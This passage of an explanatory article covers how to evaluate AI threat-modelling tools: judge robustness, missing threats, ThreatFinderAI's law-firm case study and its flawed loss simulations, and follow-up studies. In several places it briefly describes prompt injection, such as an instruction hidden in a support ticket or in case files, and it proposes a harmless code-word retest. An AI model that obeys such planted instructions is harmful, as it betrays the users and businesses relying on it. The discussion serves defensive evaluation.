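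| The refund now goes to a new bank account | Fall on whether the attack could happen, if the model has read the rule about the original card |
| The proposed check is gone | Fall on "actionable" only |
| Every sentence has new wording but the same meaning | Stay the same |
| Three sentences of general security advice follow the description | Stay the same |

With 20 good threats, this makes 60 damaged copies and 40 with harmless changes. A model that lowers its score for 54 of the damaged copies looks reliable, unless it also changes its score for 30 of the harmless ones. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses a variant in which the model sees the original and the damaged answer together and picks the better one. It presents each pair in both orders, which also shows whether the model prefers whichever answer comes first.

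The scores should also stay much the same when the evaluator repeats the rating. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic scoring of how safely language models behave, another task without an answer key. For the safer models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, and using nine runs reduced the difference to 0.9. The smallest model tested as a rater also dismissed as minor or acceptable 44% of the failures that a much stronger model rated as serious. An average score can hide this, so the evaluator should check separately how the rater treats the threats that experts consider most serious.

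### Threats that nobody rates

Rating threats one at a time doesn't reveal repetition. If a tool describes the ticket attack in five different ways, it gets five good ratings and its precision goes up. Someone should group the duplicates before the rating starts.

Omissions are a bigger problem, because a rating of the listed threats doesn't count the missing ones. Suppose one tool lists the ten most obvious threats to the shop and the experts accept all ten. Another lists 25, of which they accept 20, including the ticket attack. The first tool scores 100% and the second 80%, although the second list is far more useful. A vendor could improve its rating by having the tool leave out anything doubtful.

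People can notice omissions when they have something to compare against. The KIT raters reported missing elements more often than any other fault in the machine-made diagrams, because the bookshop's requirements were on the screen beside each diagram. Someone reviewing a list of threats has no such text to check it against. The models in the diagram test had a full description for comparison but still performed worst when something was missing.

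An evaluator can at least ask experts which threats the tool missed. *ThreatForest* prompts its expert reviewers for missing threats as well as false positives. This will probably work better if some of the experts write down their own threats before they see the tool's. The Auspex experts had already produced manual threat models, which were too varied to serve as a common reference, but each expert could still have used their own to mark every threat that Auspex had missed.

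## Judging whether a tool helps people discuss risk

An organisation might do nothing about the threats a tool lists, even if experts approve every one. That is why von der Assen and colleagues also wanted ThreatFinderAI to support discussion of risk. But people can enjoy a discussion that changes nothing, so an evaluator should look at what resulted from it.

### Four results to look for

Suppose the shop's manager, an engineer and the head clerk spend two hours discussing the tool's list. They might change the design so that a clerk's summary replaces the customer's text before a ticket enters the index. They might give a control an owner and a date, such as the engineer adding the order check by 1 March. The manager might see an estimate of the losses from small fraudulent refunds and accept them. Or the group might correct an assumption, such as the manager's belief that clerks already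 removed customers' text from closed tickets. An evaluator can easily miss a corrected assumption because nobody creates a task to track it.

| Result | Record before the session | Record during it | Check some months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed design | The current diagram and any changes already planned | Each change and the threat that prompted it | Is the change in the running system? |
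| Control with an owner | Controls that somebody has already promised | The owner's name and a date | Does the attack now fail? |
| Accepted risk | Who may accept a loss, and how large | Who accepted it, why, and until when | Did they review it when the system changed? |
| Wrong assumption | What each person believes about a few key facts | The correction and who supplied it | Do the documents contain the correction? |

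Each participant should list the main risks, and what they would do about them, before seeing the tool's output. People will be tempted to skip this step, but without these records nobody can tell whether participants made a decision during the discussion or had already made it. If the engineer had already planned the order check, it is not evidence that the tool helped.

Some methods have the team keep part of this record as it works. *TRACE* (2026), a threat-modelling method for organisations whose staff and systems are spread out, has the team write down its assumptions, exclusions and missing sources at the start. A senior reviewer approves these known gaps before anyone looks for threats. The team also labels anything in its model that has no source as an inferred assumption, so an evaluator can check these items later.

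Ownership needs particular care. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals who carry out or review these assessments, which are similar to threat modelling. The interviewees disagreed about whether the business, the legal department or the data protection officer should be responsible for them. At one organisation without such an officer, the task went to whoever seemed to understand it. An entry like "The security team will look into it" is therefore a weak way to record who owns a risk.

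An accepted risk also needs a reason. *Reproducing a Security Risk Assessment Using Computer Aided Design* (2025) describes rebuilding a published assessment of an autonomous ship in a modelling tool. The tool warns users when they mark a risk as accepted but the model contains no countermeasure to support that. The paper also notes that one scenario's score in the published assessment rose from 3 to 4 after the proposed countermeasures. Somebody should have been asked to explain the increase, though there may be a good reason for it.

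A short discussion can correct a specialist's beliefs. In *The Danger Within* (2024), a security engineer who knew nothing about voting systems used an insider-threat tool to analyse remote voting. The resulting threat model listed 16 threats to ten steps of the process. An expert on the voting process studied it for 15 minutes and pointed out that one of the threats had already happened, which the engineer didn't know.

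### A law firm considers a language model

Von der Assen and colleagues used a legal advisory firm to test whether ThreatFinderAI helps people discuss risk. After analysing a case, the firm's advisers often have to send an objection letter, which an assistant prepares by filling in a template with customer and case details. The firm wondered whether a language model could prepare these letters. It already kept customer data in a cloud-based system. The new design added a second cloud platform for the model and a connection to a commercial service that supplies case files.

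The firm's domain expert helped choose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the goal. Integrity seemed less critical because an adviser would check each letter, and availability because staff could still write letters by hand. A cloud architect then drew the system. ThreatFinderAI identified ten assets and displayed the four that matched the goal: customer information, case files, the model's input and its output. It suggested six threats to customer information. Because the firm wouldn't train the model on customer data, the architect filtered out the threats that arise while a model is being developed, leaving three.

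| Threat | Decision | Countermeasures from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data leaks through the prompt | Kept | Send less data or anonymise it, restrict access to customer information, encrypt the connection |
| Sensitive data, such as customer details or copyrighted text, appears in the output | Kept | Filter sensitive fields, monitor and retain output, review each letter by hand |
| Somebody steals data from the customer system | Set aside, because the firm already faced this threat without the model | None looked up |

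The firm considered all these countermeasures feasible. The revised design would anonymise prompts automatically, log the model's input and output, and have somebody review the output before it became a letter. Two risks remained. Anonymisation could fail, which might lead to a data protection fine and the loss of customers. A reviewer could also overlook copyrighted material from the case files, which might lead to a legal dispute with their supplier.

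The case study clearly produced only one of the four results in the earlier table, a design changed on paper. Von der Assen and colleagues name no owners for the countermeasures and don't report whether anybody accepted the residual risks or whether the firm adopted the system. They also don't describe the discussion, so readers can't tell who changed their mind about what.

A record of it would have been useful, because the design raises at least two more questions and we can't tell whether anybody asked them. The log of prompts and letters could become another store of customer data unless the software anonymises the text before logging it. The case files may also contain text written by an opponent, who could hide an instruction to the model there, as the shop's customer does in a support ticket. The firm excluded the files because it didn't own them, but that doesn't make them safe to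 read. An adviser would probably notice if the resulting letter was strange.

### How the tool turns estimates into losses

Many threat-modelling methods rank threats with abstract scores. Von der Assen, Franco and colleagues (2024) argue in *QuantTM* that decision-makers find such scores hard to interpret, which can hinder discussion of what to spend on security. ThreatFinderAI therefore estimates losses in money, such as the firm's possible data protection fine.

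The user first gives a range for the loss per event and a level of confidence in it. Here the range was CHF 10,000 to CHF 100,000, with 90% confidence. ThreatFinderAI fits a *log-normal distribution* to these estimates, which means that the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. This suits losses that can't fall below zero but are occasionally enormous. The usual way to fit the curve is

μ = (ln lowest + ln highest) / 2

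σ = (ln highest − ln lowest) / (2 × 1.645)

where μ is the centre of the bell curve, σ is its spread, and 1.645 is the value for a 90% range. On this reading, half of all fines are below about CHF 31,600, one in 20 is below CHF 10,000, and one in 20 is above CHF 100,000. The average is about CHF 40,400, because a few very large fines pull it up.

Next comes a range for the number of events. The firm expected between zero and two fines in ten years. ThreatFinderAI represents this with a *Poisson distribution*, which gives the probability of each number of events when they happen independently at a steady average rate, λ:

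probability of k events = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

If the firm expected an average of one fine per decade, it would have a 37% chance of no fines in a given decade, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more.

The program then simulates the ten years 100,000 times. Each time, it draws a number of events and a loss for each, then adds up the losses. One simulated decade might have fines of CHF 18,000 and CHF 45,000, for a total of CHF 63,000, and the next might have none. ThreatFinderAI reports three of these totals. A fifth of all the totals are below the "optimistic" one, half are below the "expected" one, and four fifths are below the "pessimistic" one. It also plots the chance that losses exceed any given amount.

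The label "expected" is slightly misleading because statisticians use "expected loss" for the average, and this figure is the median. The two can differ a lot when a few totals are very large.

### Checking the published figures

The table gives the firm's estimates and the simulated totals. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the highest number of events multiplied by the highest loss.

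| Scenario | Events in ten years | Loss per event (CHF) | Median total | 80th percentile | Highest number × highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 139,647 | 233,629 | 200,000 |
| Customer losses | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 | 2,500,000 |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 292,027 | 582,141 | 300,000 |

In all three scenarios, the 80th percentile is higher than the figure in the last column, so at least a fifth of the simulated decades had totals above that figure. That is far too many if both upper limits are meant to be unusual. Some totals could still exceed it, because the ranges are 90% confidence limits rather than hard caps, and some losses and some numbers of events should fall outside them.

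The medians are also too high. If the firm had used the top of each range as the average number of events, such as five customer losses per decade from a range of zero to five, the average total would be about CHF 1.26 million for customer losses, CHF 81,000 for the fine and CHF 246,000 for the legal dispute. Each published median is higher than the corresponding average, although medians in this kind of simulation are normally below the average. A median of CHF 1.82 million for customer losses would require an average of more than seven events.

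The most likely explanation is that the program set the event rate too high, but *ThreatFinderAI*, by von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues, doesn't explain how the program sets it. A Poisson distribution has only one adjustable number, λ, while the user enters a minimum, a maximum and a confidence level, so usually no value of λ fits all three. In the paper's demonstration, which used a customer-care assistant much like the shop's, the estimate was one to three incidents at USD 10,000 to USD 100,000 each. Even with an average of two incidents, a Poisson distribution gives a 14% chance of none and a 14% chance of more than three.

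The period the results cover is also unclear. Von der Assen and colleagues call the law firm's results annualised, but the estimates cover ten years. IT Magazine's *Putting Numbers on Cyber Risk* treats the timeframe as part of the definition of a risk and notes that most analyses use twelve months. If the firm's partners take the median for customer losses as an annual figure, they will expect to lose CHF 1.8 million a year. If they instead use 2.5 events per decade, the middle of their own range, the average is about CHF 63,000 a year. A system that saved the firm CHF 200,000 a year in assistants' time would seem worthwhile only on the second figure.

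### Testing the discussion and the numbers separately

Despite these problems, the chart could have led to a good discussion. Customer losses are the largest of the three risks by any of these calculations. Von der Assen and colleagues suggest letting customers choose between a semi-automated service and a more expensive one done entirely by experts. Customers who had agreed to the use of a language model might be less likely to leave if something went wrong. That idea is worth discussing whether the risk is CHF 63,000 a year or much more.

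A team can therefore find a chart useful even when its figures are wrong by a factor of ten or more, and asking people whether it helped won't reveal the error. Users may not notice the error either, because the program's precise figures make the guesses behind them look more reliable than they are. The case study reports the median fine to the nearest franc, although the highest estimate for a fine was ten times the lowest.

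An evaluator can test a simulator by entering a case with a known answer. If the shop averages 50 fraudulent refunds a year and loses a fixed £80 on each, the median annual loss should be about £4,000 and the 80th percentile about £4,480. A median of £9,000 would mean the simulator is faulty. The evaluator can also check that losses rise when more events are entered, and that the result changes accordingly when the period is cut from ten years to one.

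Correct arithmetic doesn't make the estimates right. Where records exist, an analyst can use them to set the event rate. *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting* (Lefler, 2026) does this for ransomware, using figures from an annual report on data breaches. There is no comparable source for failed anonymisation in objection letters, but the firm could at least ask three people separately for their ranges. If one says zero to two fines and another says five to ten, they should discuss why their ranges differ before anyone runs a simulation.

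An evaluator could test whether a chart helps the discussion by giving some teams only the list of threats and others the list with a correct chart, then comparing the decisions they record. If both groups choose the same countermeasures for the same reasons, the chart added little, even if people liked it.

### Following the results in New York

The most detailed attempt to follow outcomes took place at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's systems. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling there in 2017 and describe the results in *The Battle for New York*. The study did not involve an automatic threat-modelling tool or AI systems, but an evaluator of tools could copy much of its procedure.

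The 25 participants were volunteers and made up 37% of the organisation's staff. None had used a threat-modelling method before. Each attended a one-hour class on a method called Center of Gravity, then had up to an hour to apply it to their own job, which took 37 minutes on average. In this method, which comes from military planning, people identify the asset on which everything else depends, work out what that asset needs and how it could fail, and write a defence plan.

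The participants' plans contained 147 countermeasures. Participants considered 33% new, 31% improvements on existing defences, and the rest already in place. Two senior leaders judged the plans without knowing who had written them. They thought that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. One of the weaker plans consisted of a few phrases such as "Better change control". The researchers also included a fictitious participant's entry to check that the leaders were paying attention, and the leaders rejected it.

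Twelve of the 25 participants said they had discovered capabilities, needs or weaknesses they had never considered. An administrative employee, for example, realised what could happen because a wiki and a shared drive were open to everybody. Within a week of the sessions, six participants had turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, with work planned two weeks at a time. After 30 days, 21 participants said they had carried out at least one of their countermeasures, and 20 were using ideas from the method in their daily work. Of the five who were not, four said they had been too busy.

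After 120 days, the organisation had introduced eight new categories of controls based on the plans. The researchers had access to logs and reports for three of the controls.

| New control | Result within 120 days |
|---|---|
| 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A second login step for 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to hijack five privileged accounts |
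| A 24-hour trial in which 17 outside researchers looked for flaws | Found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server, which staff then fixed |

This is much better evidence than a satisfaction survey. Staff verified the incidents, and the controls covered places that had lacked them, so the detections can fairly be credited to the controls. It is less certain that they can be credited to threat modelling, because Stevens and colleagues were working in a live organisation and could not run a comparative experiment. Staff who had spent the same two hours listing improvements without any method might also have asked for sensors and a second login step, both standard advice. But the organisation already followed the usual security standards and still hadn't taken these steps, so something about the sessions seems to have prompted them.

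The number of intrusion attempts detected also depends on how many attackers try and how many sensors are in place, so it could rise without the defence plans being any better. Senior leaders who supported the study also judged the plans, and one of the paper's authors worked for the organisation. The study supports the conclusion that, after the sessions, people carried out much of what they had planned and some of it stopped real attacks. This is more modest than the subtitle of an article about the project, *Applied Digital Threat Modeling: It Works* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2019).

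### Tracking decisions about AI systems

No study of this kind seems to exist for threat modelling of AI systems. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues warn that their survey of seven developers isn't evidence of long-term adoption. The developers said adoption would require things such as checklists, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to the firm's ticketing system. Senior and Taylor, in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, propose repeating a tool's risk assessment throughout an AI system's life so that its owners can track the risks. They describe how this could work but haven't yet followed a real system.

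The nearest evidence comes from *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), which studied how developers responded to 1,359 reported vulnerabilities in AI applications. Developers started work on 1,089 of them (80.1%), but 198 of those were still exploitable afterwards. Of the 270 with no visible repair work, 121 received a reply, and developers closed 43 of those reports without a verified fix. In one case, a misspelt setting made an application silently switch to a more permissive check. The developer added a warning to the documentation and left the repair for later.

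An evaluator who counts replies or closed tickets would therefore overstate what a session achieved. Trying the attack again is safer. At the shop, somebody could open a support ticket asking the assistant to include a harmless code word in its answers, wait until a clerk has closed the ticket, and ask a related question as another customer. If the code word appears, the attack still works, regardless of its status in the tracker.

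Incidents are a poor measure for a single small organisation. If the ticket attack has a 10% chance of happening in a year, the shop will probably go six months without one even if nobody has fixed anything. Completed and tested countermeasures are a better measure over such a short period.

The shop could also get a comparison group from its own list of threats. Suppose reviewers accept 20 of a tool's threats as valid and roughly equal in importance, after removing any that are too serious to wait. The evaluator randomly picks ten for the team to discuss and puts the other ten straight into the ticketing system. Six months later, someone who doesn't know which threats were discussed tests whether each of the 20 has been dealt with. If the team has dealt with eight of the discussed threats and four of the others, discussion may have doubled the rate. With so few threats, a difference at least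 that large would happen by chance about 17% of the time, so the evaluator would need to repeat the exercise with several teams.
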